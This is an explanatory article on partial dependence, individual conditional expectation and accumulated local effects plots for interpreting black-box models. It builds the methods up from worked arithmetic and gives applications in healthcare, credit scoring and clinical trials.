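# Partial dependence, individual conditional expectation and accumulated local effects: three ways to plot how one covariate affects a black-box model

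## What an effect curve shows and what it is computed from

Partial dependence (PD), individual conditional expectation (ICE) and accumulated local effects (ALE) are three ways to plot how a fitted statistical or machine-learning model's predictions change with one of its inputs. Each method produces effect curves, which plot predictions, or changes in predictions, against the value of that input. Analysts use effect curves mainly for models too complicated to interpret directly, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees.

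A PD curve, which Friedman introduced in *Greedy function approximation* (2001), gives the average prediction at each value of the chosen input when every row of a dataset is set to that value and the other inputs stay as observed. An ICE curve, which Goldstein and colleagues proposed in 2015, gives the prediction for a single row as the chosen input varies and the rest of the row stays fixed. An ALE curve, which Apley and Zhu introduced in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016), adds up small changes in prediction along the input's range, each averaged over rows whose observed value of the input is close to that point. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) still describes PD as the classical tool for showing how one input affects a model's predictions.

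### Models, covariates and queries

Suppose a table has one row per case, d input columns and an outcome column y. Each input column is a covariate, also called a feature or predictor. A model fitted to the table is a function f(x1, ..., xd) that predicts y for any row of inputs. If y is a category, such as ill or healthy, f usually returns the probability of one category.

In a typical case from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) fit a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to 1,189 patient records from five hospital systems. The 11 covariates include age, serum cholesterol and the highest heart rate the patient reached, and the model predicts the probability of coronary artery disease.

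In this report, a black-box model is a fitted function f that an analyst can query at any row of covariate values but whose internal workings the analyst does not use. A query is one evaluation of f at one complete row. The term "black-box" applies even when the analyst could inspect those workings, for example by tracing the trees of a random forest.

The effect of a covariate can be read directly from some models, without querying them. In a linear model, f = b0 + b1x1 + ... + bdxd, each extra unit of x1 adds b1 to the prediction, whatever the values of the other covariates. A random forest has no such coefficient, and plotting the whole function is rarely an option. As Friedman points out, a graph can show a function of one variable and a contour or mesh plot can show a function of two, but functions of more variables are harder to picture. An analyst could hold the other covariates fixed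 and plot a slice, but the number of possible slices grows quickly. With ten other covariates and only five values of each, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million.

The heart-disease model needs a complete row as input, so to get a prediction at age 60, the analyst must also supply a cholesterol level, a heart rate and eight other values. Every effect curve therefore depends on what the analyst puts in the other columns.

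### The marginal and the conditional distribution

Values for the other covariates can be drawn from either their marginal or their conditional distribution in the data. The marginal distribution covers the whole dataset, while the conditional distribution covers only the rows that share a given value of the plotted covariate. For example, if the plotted covariate is age in a dataset of credit applicants aged 20 to 70, years of employment might range from zero to fifty overall, but only from zero to about six among applicants aged 22.

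If the covariates are independent, the marginal and conditional distributions are the same, so the choice between them makes no difference. Apley and Zhu illustrate strong dependence with 200 points scattered tightly around the line x2 = x1. At x1 = 0.3, x2 varies over its full range under the marginal distribution but stays near 0.3 under the conditional distribution.

Averaging predictions for 22-year-olds over the marginal distribution means querying the model at a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment, a combination that no training row resembles. Apley and Zhu object that a flexible model cannot be expected to predict reliably there. Averaging over the conditional distribution avoids such rows but compares 22-year-olds who have short work histories with 60-year-olds who have long ones, so the curve mixes the effect of age with the effect of employment. Friedman rejected conditional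 averaging for this reason in 2001, and Apley and Zhu agree. Their method keeps the conditional distribution but averages changes in prediction instead of the predictions themselves.

### Main effects, interactions and additive models

A main effect is the part of f that depends on one covariate alone. In f = 3x1 + x2², the main effect of x1 is 3x1. Two covariates interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. In f = x1x2, for example, an extra unit of x1 adds x2 to the prediction. An additive model is a sum of one-covariate functions, so it has no interactions. These functions can have any shape, so 3x1 + x2² is additive although it is not linear.

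Any well-behaved function of two covariates can take the form

f(x1, x2) = g0 + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + g12(x1, x2),

with a constant, two main effects and an interaction. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, gives the general version, with one term for every subset of the covariates. The 11 covariates of the heart-disease model would produce 2,048 terms: the constant, 11 main effects, 55 pairwise interactions and 1,981 terms of higher order. An effect curve for one covariate is an attempt to show one of the 11.

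The split is not unique without a further rule. The product x1x2 can be treated as pure interaction, but it also equals (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) + x1 + x2 − 1, which contains a main effect for each covariate. Different rules give different main effects for the same function, which is one reason two correct plots of one model can disagree.

Interactions are common in fitted models. Friedman modelled the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemical constituents and found a strong interaction between gallium and zirconium. The prediction hardly varied with either element when the other was at its lowest level, and it depended more on each as the other increased. A single curve for gallium cannot show how its effect changes with zirconium.

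In an additive model, by contrast, every slice along x1 has the same shape, and changing the other covariates only moves it up or down. Apley and Zhu show that PD and ALE then both recover the true function of x1 up to a constant, however strongly the covariates are correlated. If the covariates are independent, the marginal and conditional distributions coincide, so averaging small changes and adding them up gives the same curve as averaging the predictions, again up to a constant. With unlimited data, PD and ALE can therefore differ in shape only when the covariates are dependent and the model contains interactions.

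### Why analysts want the curves

One use of an effect curve is to check a model against what specialists already know. Apley and Zhu give the example of a model in which the predicted risk of a cardiac event falls as patients age. The analyst needs to know about such a pattern, because either the model is unreliable or the pattern is a surprising discovery. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a real case, reported by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, in which a model predicted a lower risk of complications for patients with asthma. The training data contained that pattern because hospitals treat such patients aggressively, but a doctor who used the prediction to decide who needed care could do harm.

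A ranking of covariates by importance would not expose an error of this kind, because it measures only how much each covariate contributes to the predictions. An effect curve shows whether higher values raise or lower the risk and at what level the effect begins, which a ranking leaves out, as Padmanabhan and colleagues note.

Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to check how age affects a credit-scoring model. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes Regulation B, which prohibits discrimination in lending. Under *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender generally may not consider race or sex, but a statistically sound scoring system may use age if it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones.

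The age rule requires that the oldest applicants receive at least as many points as the most favoured younger group. An examiner can check this on a traditional scorecard by reading the points for each age band. A model built from boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) has no such points, so a curve of the score against age is a natural substitute. It is imperfect because an average curve can stay level after 62 even when the model lowers the scores of some older applicants and raises those of others.

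Financial supervisors in general expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements. Its main list of techniques consists of methods that explain individual predictions, such as stating the smallest change that would have turned a refusal into an approval, while ICE and ALE plots appear in a footnote. Effect curves seem to be a secondary tool in this field, although they fit the regulator's question about age rather well.

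Researchers also use the curves to form hypotheses. Apley and Zhu mention searching medical records for new disease risk factors, where an unexpected bend or threshold in a curve may be worth a proper study. The curve shows an association in the model's predictions, and Padmanabhan and colleagues warn against reading it as causal.

### Which models the methods suit

All three methods are post-hoc, meaning that the analyst applies them after fitting and leaves the model unchanged. They are also model-agnostic, so they work with any type of model, because they use the model only to obtain predictions. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes the procedure that model-agnostic methods share. The analyst samples rows from the data, alters them, obtains predictions for the altered rows and aggregates the results. An analyst can therefore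 draw the same plot for a neural network and a random forest and compare them, or study a model that runs on another company's server. The procedure requires rows of data as well as access to the model.

The same tools work on computer simulations, which also turn named inputs into a numerical output. Simulations are often slow, so engineers fit a surrogate, a fast approximation based on a limited number of runs, and query that instead. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) review PD, ICE and ALE for this setting in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*. Unlike analysts of medical or credit records, engineers can often choose which runs to make and so vary the inputs independently. But their curves describe the surrogate, and Palar and colleagues caution that trends drawn from an inaccurate surrogate will misrepresent the simulation.

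The inputs must be named columns whose values an analyst can change one at a time. Tabular data meet this condition, but the raw text given to a large language model has no column to put on the horizontal axis, and someone has to decide how to divide it into units. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that explains language models' output and lets users choose words, sentences, paragraphs or spans of their own as the units, because meaning often extends over several words. An effect curve also needs a single number from each query, but language models usually pick each successive word partly at random, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain, so the same input can produce different answers.

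One way around the problem is to convert the text into columns first. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) uses a language model to extract named categories from raw text, including Kickstarter and Stack Overflow data, and passes them to a separate prediction model. An analyst could plot the second model's predictions against any of these categories. The plot would describe only the second model, not how the language model extracted the categories from the text.

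### A four-row example

The dataset below has only four rows and two covariates, so the arithmetic of all three methods is easy to follow. The fitted model is f(x1, x2) = x1 × x2.

| Row | x1 | x2 | Prediction f(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The covariates are perfectly correlated, since x2 equals x1 in every row. Whole-number values from 1 to 4 give sixteen possible combinations of x1 and x2, and only four of them appear in the data. The model also gives predictions for the other twelve. For example, it predicts 4 at (1, 4), but the data contain no row there to check that prediction against.

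The marginal distribution of x2 gives equal weight to 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its conditional distribution at x1 = 2 puts all the weight on 2.

The covariates also interact. Adding one unit to x1 while x2 stays fixed raises the prediction by 1 in the first row and by 4 in the last. The example thus combines dependence with interaction, the two conditions under which PD and ALE can differ, and it is small enough to work out every average by hand.

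## Partial dependence: one average curve for the whole dataset

Friedman devised PD to interpret boosted trees. *Greedy function approximation* (*Annals of Statistics*, October 2001) is mainly about gradient boosting, the procedure that builds these models. Friedman notes that a single small tree is easy to read but predicts poorly. Boosted trees predict much better but had a reputation for being impossible to interpret, so Friedman ranked the covariates by their influence on the predictions and then drew PD plots for the top few.

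PD works with any black-box model, and researchers in other fields soon adopted it. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014), an early version of the paper that introduced ICE curves, lists applications to a voter-mobilisation experiment, criminal justice forecasts and the distribution of a freshwater eel. PD is still widely used in healthcare, ecology and economics, according to *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026).

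### Definition and algorithm

Let x1 be the covariate to plot and let X_other stand for all the others. The PD function is

PD(x1) = E[f(x1, X_other)],

where E denotes the average over the marginal distribution of X_other. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so the analyst uses the n rows of the dataset in its place:

estimated PD(x1) = (1/n) Σ f(x1, x_other,i),

where x_other,i holds the other covariates of row i and the sum runs over all n rows.

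Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, give the procedure as a short algorithm:

1. Choose a grid of values for x1, such as every value that occurs in the data, or only the deciles.
2. Copy the dataset and replace the whole x1 column with one grid value.
3. Query the model at every row of the copy.
4. Average the predictions to get the height of the curve at that grid value.
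5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other grid values and plot the averages.

A grid of k values takes k × n queries. For the heart-disease model, 1,189 patients and a grid of 20 ages make 23,780 queries. Faster algorithms exist for tree models, but Wettenstein and colleagues report that common software such as scikit-learn still uses the plain procedure as standard.

The covariate can also be categorical. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, uses a model that predicts how many bicycles a rental scheme will hire out each day. To plot the effect of the season, the analyst labels every day in the dataset "summer", averages the predictions, and repeats this for the other three seasons, which gives four averages. The definition also extends to two covariates at once, in which case the analyst overwrites both columns and plots a surface.

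### The four-row table

For the model f = x1 × x2 and the grid 1, 2, 3, 4, the calculation looks like this:

| x1 set to | Row 1 (x2 = 1) | Row 2 (x2 = 2) | Row 3 (x2 = 3) | Row 4 (x2 = 4) | PD (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 10 |

The PD curve is the straight line 2.5x1, where 2.5 is the mean of x2. Drawing it takes 16 queries, 12 of them at combinations not in the data.

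At x1 = 4 the curve has a height of 10, but the only observed row with x1 = 4 has a prediction of 16. That row also has the highest x2, whereas the PD curve averages the predictions for all rows with x1 set to 4, including those with lower x2. The curve's slope of 2.5 is also an average. One more unit of x1 adds 1, 2, 3 or 4 to the prediction, depending on the row.

The curve still has the same shape as the x1 part of the model. Friedman shows that this holds whenever the model is a product of a function of x1 and a function of the other covariates, because averaging only replaces the second function with its mean. Apley and Zhu confirm that the result also holds when the covariates are correlated, but they doubt whether it is desirable when the covariates are dependent. In the table, the curve's slope of 2.5 at x1 = 4 is a poor guide to the only case with that value, where the slope is 4.

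### Additive recovery

PD has a firmer claim when the model is additive. Suppose x1 does not interact with the other covariates, so that f(x1, x_other) = g(x1) + h(x_other). Then

PD(x1) = E[g(x1) + h(X_other)]
= g(x1) + E[h(X_other)].

The last term does not contain x1, so the curve equals the true function g up to a constant, a property called additive recovery. It holds even when the covariates are correlated, because the proof does not depend on their joint distribution. The estimated curve also has exactly the right shape in a sample of any size, because averaging h over the rows still gives a constant. The other covariates may interact with each other, as long as none interacts with x1.

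Greenwell and colleagues work through a linear example, f = 1 + 3x1 − 5x2, in which both covariates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The PD curves are −1.5 + 3x1 for x1 and 2.5 − 5x2 for x2. Each slope equals the covariate's coefficient in the model, and the intercept shifts by the average contribution of the other covariate.

Averaging over the conditional distribution does not have this property. If the model for the four-row table were x1 + x2, the PD curve would be x1 + 2.5, with the correct slope of 1. Averaging predictions over the rows with each value of x1 would give 2x1, because x2 rises with x1. *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (2025) therefore includes the conditional average, or M plot, in its simulations only as a reference.

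PD plots describe each covariate's contribution completely when the model is additive, as in one real example from Friedman's paper. The example uses 9,409 questionnaires from shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area to predict income from 13 other answers. Trees with a single split can produce only an additive model, and larger trees barely improved on it, reducing the average error from 0.60 to 0.59 of the error from always predicting the median. Friedman therefore kept the additive model, in which predicted income rises with age up to the 45–54 bracket and then falls. For the garnet data, larger trees reduced the same measure from 0.58 to 0.46, so a model without interactions would have been considerably less accurate.

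Partial dependence recovers a covariate's additive term only if the fitted model is additive, which it may not be even when the process that generated the data is. A flexible model can contain interactions that the process lacks, especially at combinations of covariates absent from the training data.

### When the model is not additive

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove a weaker result for models with interactions. Adding the mean prediction to the PD curves of all covariates, each shifted to have mean zero over the data, gives an additive function. If the covariates are independent, no other additive function comes closer to the model in mean squared error.

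When the covariates are independent, the PD curve at x1 equals the average prediction among cases with that value of x1. Subtracting the sum of the curves from the model therefore leaves a remainder that averages to zero at every value of every covariate, so no function of one covariate can capture any of it. The remainder consists entirely of interactions, which any one-covariate plot would miss.

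This guarantee fails when the covariates are dependent, as the four-row table shows. The mean prediction is 7.5, and the two shifted curves are 2.5x1 − 6.25 and 2.5x2 − 6.25. Adding the mean and both curves gives 0, 5, 10 and 15 for the four rows, each off by 1 from the actual predictions of 1, 4, 9 and 16. The additive function ½x1² + ½x2² matches all four predictions exactly, so the PD curves are not the best additive summary of the model on these data.

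Selbæk and Hammer also measured how well summed curves reproduce a model's predictions on new rows. They used an R² score, where 1 means perfect reproduction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, PD averaged 0.70 and ALE 0.71, too close to separate. Curves built with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the covariates, averaged 0.80. PD scored slightly higher than SHAP on all five artificial datasets with independent covariates, as the theorem implies.

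The scores suggest that one-covariate curves often capture most of what a model does, even when the covariates are correlated. The scores are less informative about any single plot. The test adds all the curves together and evaluates the sum on rows that resemble the training data, so errors in one curve can offset errors in another.

### The case for PD in its users' terms

A PD curve shows what the model would predict, on average, if every case in the dataset had the same value of one covariate. For the bicycle model, the height of the curve at 20 degrees is the average number of rentals the model would predict if every day in the dataset had been 20 degrees. The curve rises up to about that temperature, flattens, and drops slightly around 30. The calculation is simple, and according to *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, lay people usually grasp the idea quickly, though that claim comes from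 a teacher's experience rather than a controlled study.

Every point on the curve also averages over the same population. The difference between two points a and b is

PD(b) − PD(a) = (1/n) Σ [f(b, x_other,i) − f(a, x_other,i)],

so each row serves as its own comparison. Suppose an examiner compares a credit-scoring model's PD at ages 55 and 65. Both averages use the same applicants with the same incomes and work histories, and any gap between them must come from the age entered into the model.

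The vertical axis is in the units of the prediction, such as rentals per day or the probability of coronary artery disease, so a reader can judge whether an effect is large enough to matter and what level the predictions reach. Some analysts remove the level to make curves easier to compare. Friedman, for instance, shifted each of the income curves to have a mean of zero.

Common units also let analysts compare covariates. Greenwell and colleagues measure the importance of a numerical covariate by the standard deviation of its PD curve, reasoning that a flat curve indicates little influence. They tried this on a boosted-tree model of house prices in Ames, Iowa. The top three covariates were the same as in the model's built-in importance ranking, but the order of neighbourhood and living area was reversed. The measure can miss a covariate that acts mainly through interactions, since its average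 curve may be nearly flat.

The "if" in the question applies only to the model's input, not to people's actual circumstances.

### Using PD to train a model

Analysts normally compute PD after fitting a model. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, July 2026) uses it during training instead. The method applies when specialists already know the general form of an effect. For example, engineers expect the strength of concrete to grow with the logarithm of its age, so the PD curve for age should have the form a × ln(age) + b.

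The method trains a neural network to minimise

(1 − λ) × (prediction error) + λ × (PD error),

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The prediction error is the usual mean squared difference between predictions and outcomes. The PD error is the mean squared difference between the network's PD curve and the expected form. If a and b are unknown, the procedure estimates them as well, alternating between updates to the network and updates to the target curve.

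PD is a sensible place to impose specialists' knowledge of how age affects concrete strength, because PD recovers additive effects. If the true effect of age is a separate term, the true PD curve has the same shape as that term. If the effect is a separate factor, the curve has the same shape up to a change of scale. Specialists can therefore specify the target curve without knowing how the concrete's ingredients affect its strength.

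Claes and colleagues trained networks on 100, 50 or 25 samples from a set of 1,030 concrete mixtures. The constraint reduced prediction errors most when data were scarcest, and the advantage disappeared with enough samples. In a harder test, they removed all concrete older than 15 days from the training data and had the networks make predictions about older samples. Ordinary networks did badly, but networks whose PD had to follow the logarithmic form at evenly spaced ages across the whole range did nearly as well as if older samples had been available. Imposing the form only at the ages in the training data did not reliably help, so the gain depended on adding knowledge about the missing ages.

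In a simulation with correlated covariates, constrained networks trained on 50 samples were at least about as accurate as unconstrained ones trained on 300. Claes and colleagues think the constraint may also lead a network to use the intended covariate rather than a correlated substitute, though they did not test this separately. The main drawback is computing time, because each PD value requires running the network on every row, and the values must be recomputed each time the network changes during training. Using a random subset of rows would take less computation but make the estimates noisier.

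### Friedman's caveat and two objections

Friedman presented PD as a useful summary only if the dependence on the other covariates "is not too strong". Dependence here means how much the shape of a slice along x1 changes with the values of the other covariates. The caveat is therefore about interactions, not correlation, and Goldstein and colleagues read it the same way.

Friedman also suggested three ways to deal with interactions. Analysts can plot strongly interacting covariates together on a two-way surface. They can check how closely the predictions follow the sum or product of two PD functions, one for the plotted covariate and one for all the others jointly. They can also draw slices for a few randomly chosen rows and see how far these differ from the average curve.

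When covariates are correlated, the PD average includes predictions for cases that hardly ever occur, like the 12 unobserved combinations in the four-row table. Apley and Zhu call this extrapolation a serious pitfall, and the caveat doesn't cover it.

Goldstein and colleagues object instead that opposite effects can cancel. If x2 took the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 in the four-row table, the slopes of the model x1 × x2 along x1 would average to zero. The PD curve would then be flat, even though varying x1 would change the prediction in every row.

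## Individual conditional expectation: one curve for each case

An ICE plot shows the separate curves that go into a PD average. The curve for row i is

ICE_i(x1) = f(x1, x_other,i).

PD and ICE plots use the same queries, so an analyst who has saved the predictions behind a PD curve can draw the ICE plot without querying the model again.

In the four-row table, the ICE curves are straight lines through the origin with slopes of 1, 2, 3 and 4. None of them has the PD line's slope of 2.5.

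*Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, gives an example in which a random forest predicts the probability of cervical cancer from a woman's risk factors. The PD curve rises around age 50. Most of the individual curves do the same, but for a few women the predicted probability is high from a young age and changes little as age increases.

### Opposite effects that cancel

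Goldstein and colleagues show how badly an average can mislead with 1,000 simulated rows from the formula

Y = 0.2X1 − 5X2 + 10X2 × 1(X3 ≥ 0) + noise,

where 1(X3 ≥ 0) equals 1 if X3 is at least 0 and equals 0 otherwise. The three covariates are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. When X3 is negative, each extra unit of X2 lowers Y by 5. When X3 is zero or more, the third term adds 10 to that slope, so an extra unit of X2 raises Y by 5. About half the rows fall on each side, and the two effects cancel on average.

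A simple scatter plot of Y against X2 shows that X2 matters in these data, although the PD curve for X2 from a boosted-tree model is nearly flat, which suggests that it hardly does. The ICE curves form two groups, one rising steeply and the other falling steeply, both in roughly straight lines.

The covariates are independent, so extrapolation does not cause this failure, and an ALE curve would also be flat, apart from sampling error. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives a similar example with a random forest and slopes of −6 and +6. PD again shows almost no effect for the interacting covariate. For a covariate without interactions, all the ICE curves rise with only small variations, so their average loses little information.

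### Why parallel curves mean no interaction

Suppose the plotted covariate does not interact with the others, so that f(x1, x_other) = g(x1) + h(x_other). The vertical distance between the curves for rows i and j is then

f(x1, x_other,i) − f(x1, x_other,j) = h(x_other,i) − h(x_other,j).

The right-hand side does not contain x1, so the distance is the same all the way along and the curves are parallel.

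Conversely, if all the curves are parallel, then moving from a reference value x* to x1 changes the prediction by the same amount, g(x1), in every row. The prediction for any row is then g(x1) + f(x*, x_other), which is a function of x1 plus a function of the other covariates. A plot can establish this only for the rows and grid values it shows.

Goldstein and colleagues tried this check on data from the additive formula Y = X1² + X2 + noise. Their model included a term for the product X1X2, so it could have picked up an interaction that was not there. The ICE curves for X1 were parallel parabolas, which showed that the extra term contributed little. A PD plot could not have shown this, because it would show a single parabola whether or not the individual curves were parallel.

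When a model returns a probability p, the scale of the plot can also affect whether the ICE curves are parallel. A logistic regression without interaction terms is additive in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so its ICE curves are parallel on that scale. They are not parallel on the probability scale, because adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. An analyst should therefore state which scale the plot uses before reporting an interaction.

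### Centred and derivative ICE

Curves that start at very different heights are hard to compare by eye. Centred ICE removes the differences in height by subtracting each curve's own value at a reference point x*:

centred ICE_i(x1) = f(x1, x_other,i) − f(x*, x_other,i).

The centred curves all equal zero at the reference value x*. Goldstein and colleagues recommend using the lowest or highest observed value as x*. With x* = 1, the four lines in the table all start at zero and reach 3, 6, 9 and 12 at x1 = 4. In an additive model, the centred curves coincide.

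For a random forest that predicts median house prices in areas of Boston, the PD curve for the age of an area's homes is almost flat, with perhaps a slight decline. The centred ICE curves, however, spread both upwards and downwards, and the cumulative differences reach about 14% of the observed range of prices. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by the average number of rooms and found that predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas with larger homes and fall in areas with smaller ones.

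Derivative ICE plots the slope of each curve instead of its height. If the plotted covariate has no interactions, every row has the same slope at each point and the plot shows a single line. Underneath, Goldstein and colleagues plot the standard deviation of the slopes at each value of the covariate, which shows where the rows differ most. For the house-price model, the slopes are all close to zero below an age of about 60, but above it some are positive and others negative.

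Derivative ICE can locate an interaction quite precisely. In the simulation where the effects cancel, the sign of X3 determines the direction of the effect of X2, so the slopes of the ICE curves for X3 vary mainly where X3 is near zero, between −0.025 and 0.025.

Estimating the slopes takes an extra step, however. A tree-based model's predictions move in small jumps, so its raw slopes are mostly zero with occasional spikes. Goldstein and colleagues smooth each curve before calculating its slope, so the result depends partly on the smoothing method. *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* describes the derivative plot as slow to compute and rather impractical. Centred ICE needs only a subtraction and is probably the better default.

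### Individual predictions in a depression trial

One real-data example in Goldstein and colleagues' paper is a clinical trial of 156 patients with depression who received either cognitive therapy (a form of one-to-one counselling) or the antidepressant paroxetine. The outcome is the patient's score on the Hamilton scale after 15 weeks, where a lower score means less depression. A standard linear analysis found no significant difference between the two treatments.

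Goldstein and colleagues fitted a flexible model, Bayesian additive regression trees, to the treatment and 37 other covariates, such as age, income and medical history. Treatment has only two values, so each ICE curve is a line joining one patient's predicted scores under the two treatments. The PD line is flat, but the individual lines cross. After centring, they show that switching from cognitive therapy to paroxetine changes the predicted score by between about −3 and +3 points. The model generally predicts better results from cognitive therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

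DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *The Personalized Advantage Index*, cite three points as the threshold for clinical significance. They analysed 154 patients from the same trial, using a regression model in which marital status and four other covariates could alter the effect of treatment, and also found that marriage favoured cognitive therapy. This agreement suggests that the finding does not depend on the choice of model, but it is not independent confirmation, because both analyses use essentially the same patients.

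DeRubeis and colleagues also compared their predictions with the patients' actual outcomes, which an ICE plot doesn't show. For each patient, they fitted the regression to the other 153 and predicted the patient's score under both treatments. Because the trial had assigned treatments at random, only some patients had received the treatment predicted to be better for them. Among the 92 patients with a predicted advantage of at least three points, those who had received that treatment scored 3.6 points lower on average than those who had not. Across all 154 patients, the difference was only 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

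The results suggest that patients differ in which treatment suits them, but they probably overstate how well these differences can be predicted, because earlier analyses of the same sample had identified the five covariates. Leaving out one patient at a time does not correct for this reuse of the sample.

### Marking the observed value on each curve

On an ICE curve, only the point at the row's own value of the plotted covariate corresponds to the row as it appears in the data. Goldstein and colleagues mark this point with a dot. In the four-row table, the dots are at heights 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the rest of each line shows predictions for combinations of covariate values that are not in the data.

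They showed how to use the dots with a simulation in which Y = 10X1² + 1(X2 ≥ 0) + noise. Both covariates ranged from −1 to 1 but were never both positive, so one quadrant of the plane was empty. They fitted a random forest to 1,000 rows and plotted ICE curves for X1.

On the curves for rows with positive X2, all the dots lie to the left of X1 = 0. To the right, the curves have no dots but still rise roughly in proportion to X1², much like the curves for rows with negative X2. The forest has extended a pattern from the rest of the data into the empty quadrant. The extension happens to agree with the formula, but an analyst with only the 1,000 rows could not check this, and another type of model might have given a different shape. The PD curve averages these unsupported predictions with the others and does not show that they are included.

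Goldstein and colleagues trained a small neural network on about 5,000 Portuguese white wines to predict tasters' scores from 11 chemical measurements. The PD curve for pH rises in a straight line, but for many wines with little alcohol, the predicted score falls as pH increases and then rises. There are no dots on the rising part of these curves, so the rise is an extrapolation, which they attribute to the trend among wines with more alcohol.

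A stretch of curve without a dot may still be close to the data, because similar rows may have dots there. To check, the analyst needs to look at the curves of similar rows together. Colouring the curves by a second covariate makes this possible when only two covariates matter, as in the simulation. With 37 covariates, similar rows are much harder to identify.

In the depression trial, a dot at one end of each patient's line marks the treatment the patient received. The other end is the prediction for the treatment they did not receive. Because treatment was assigned at random, any patient could have received either one, so extrapolation is less of a concern than it is for the pH of wine.

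### The line-up test

Curves that are not parallel prove that the fitted model contains an interaction, but that interaction may not exist in the process that generated the data. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that apparent differences between patients in a clinical model may come from noise, overfitting or limited data.

Goldstein and colleagues therefore adapted a visual test from earlier statistical work. It hides the real plot among others that show how much the curves would vary if the plotted covariate had no interactions. The procedure for a line-up of 20 plots is as follows:

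1. Fit a model in which the plotted covariate cannot interact with the others, g(x1) + h(x_other), and record its predictions and errors.
2. Create a new set of outcomes by adding the errors back to the predictions in scrambled form, for example with their signs changed at random.
3. Fit the original type of model to the new outcomes and draw its ICE plot. Any interactions with x1 in this plot are spurious.
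4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots.
5. Insert the real plot at a random position and ask a viewer to pick out the one that looks different.

If the process is additive in x1, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the real plot. A correct choice is therefore evidence of an interaction at the 5% significance level. The result also depends on how well the model in step 1 fits the data.

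Goldstein and colleagues report that the real plot is clearly identifiable in the line-up for the treatment covariate in the depression trial. The line-up for pH in the wine data was less decisive, because two of the 20 plots stood out and only one of them was real. Choosing the real plot would still be significant at the 5% level, but they call the evidence modest.

Both outcomes rest on the inventors' own readings, without independent viewers. Li, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, explain that a strict line-up requires an observer who has not seen the real plot, and that several observers should examine it. Readers of the ICE paper have already seen the trial and wine plots before they reach the line-ups. The test is sound in principle, but its result for the trial would be more convincing if people unfamiliar with the data had picked out the same plot.

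### The case for ICE

Plotting ICE curves with the PD curve on top takes no more queries than plotting PD alone, and it shows whether the average is a fair summary. For the bicycle-rental model, *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* finds that all the curves for the weather covariates follow much the same course, so PD describes those effects well. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, reach a similar conclusion about air pollution in the Boston data. Nearly every area's predicted house price drops sharply at the same level of nitric oxides, so the drop in the PD curve does not come from a few unusual areas.

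An ICE plot can reveal that the average is not a fair summary, which a PD plot cannot do. In an ICE plot of credit scores against age, an examiner would see any curves that fall after 62, even if the average stays level, and could look up the applicants they belong to.

The curves are also easy to explain, since each describes one case. Goldstein and colleagues suggest drawing a new case's ICE curve for every covariate in turn, to see which changes would alter its prediction most. Goldstein, Kapelner and Bleich still maintain *ICEbox*, their R package for the plots, and released version 1.2 in January 2026.

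### Clutter and the lack of a single summary

With thousands of rows, the curves overlap. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, notes that this can hide the unusual curves an analyst most needs to see. Because of the overlap, Goldstein and colleagues drew only a fraction of the wines. Semi-transparent lines help, as does drawing a sample of rows, but a small sample can miss a minority group. *SpICE* (2023) criticises one software package for showing ten curves, chosen at the deciles of the outcome, however large the dataset. The paper recommends combining transparency with a stratified sample, which draws rows from each of several groups.

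Even a clear ICE plot is harder to summarize than a PD plot, whose average effect can be described in one sentence. The reader of an ICE plot has to judge how many curves depart from the average and by how much. Analysts can group similar curves or calculate a measure of their spread, but they then have to choose the groups or the measure.

The curves also do not show which covariate is responsible for an interaction, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* points out. Colouring the curves by a second covariate tests one candidate at a time. Marital status was a natural candidate in the depression trial, but an interaction that depended on three covariates together would be hard to find this way.

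### Queries away from the data

Like PD, ICE queries the model at some combinations of covariate values that never occur. For instance, if a dataset includes children and adults, an ICE plot for height will contain predictions for young children who are six feet tall. Plotting a separate curve for each case makes such predictions visible, especially if the observed values are marked, but does not make them more reliable.

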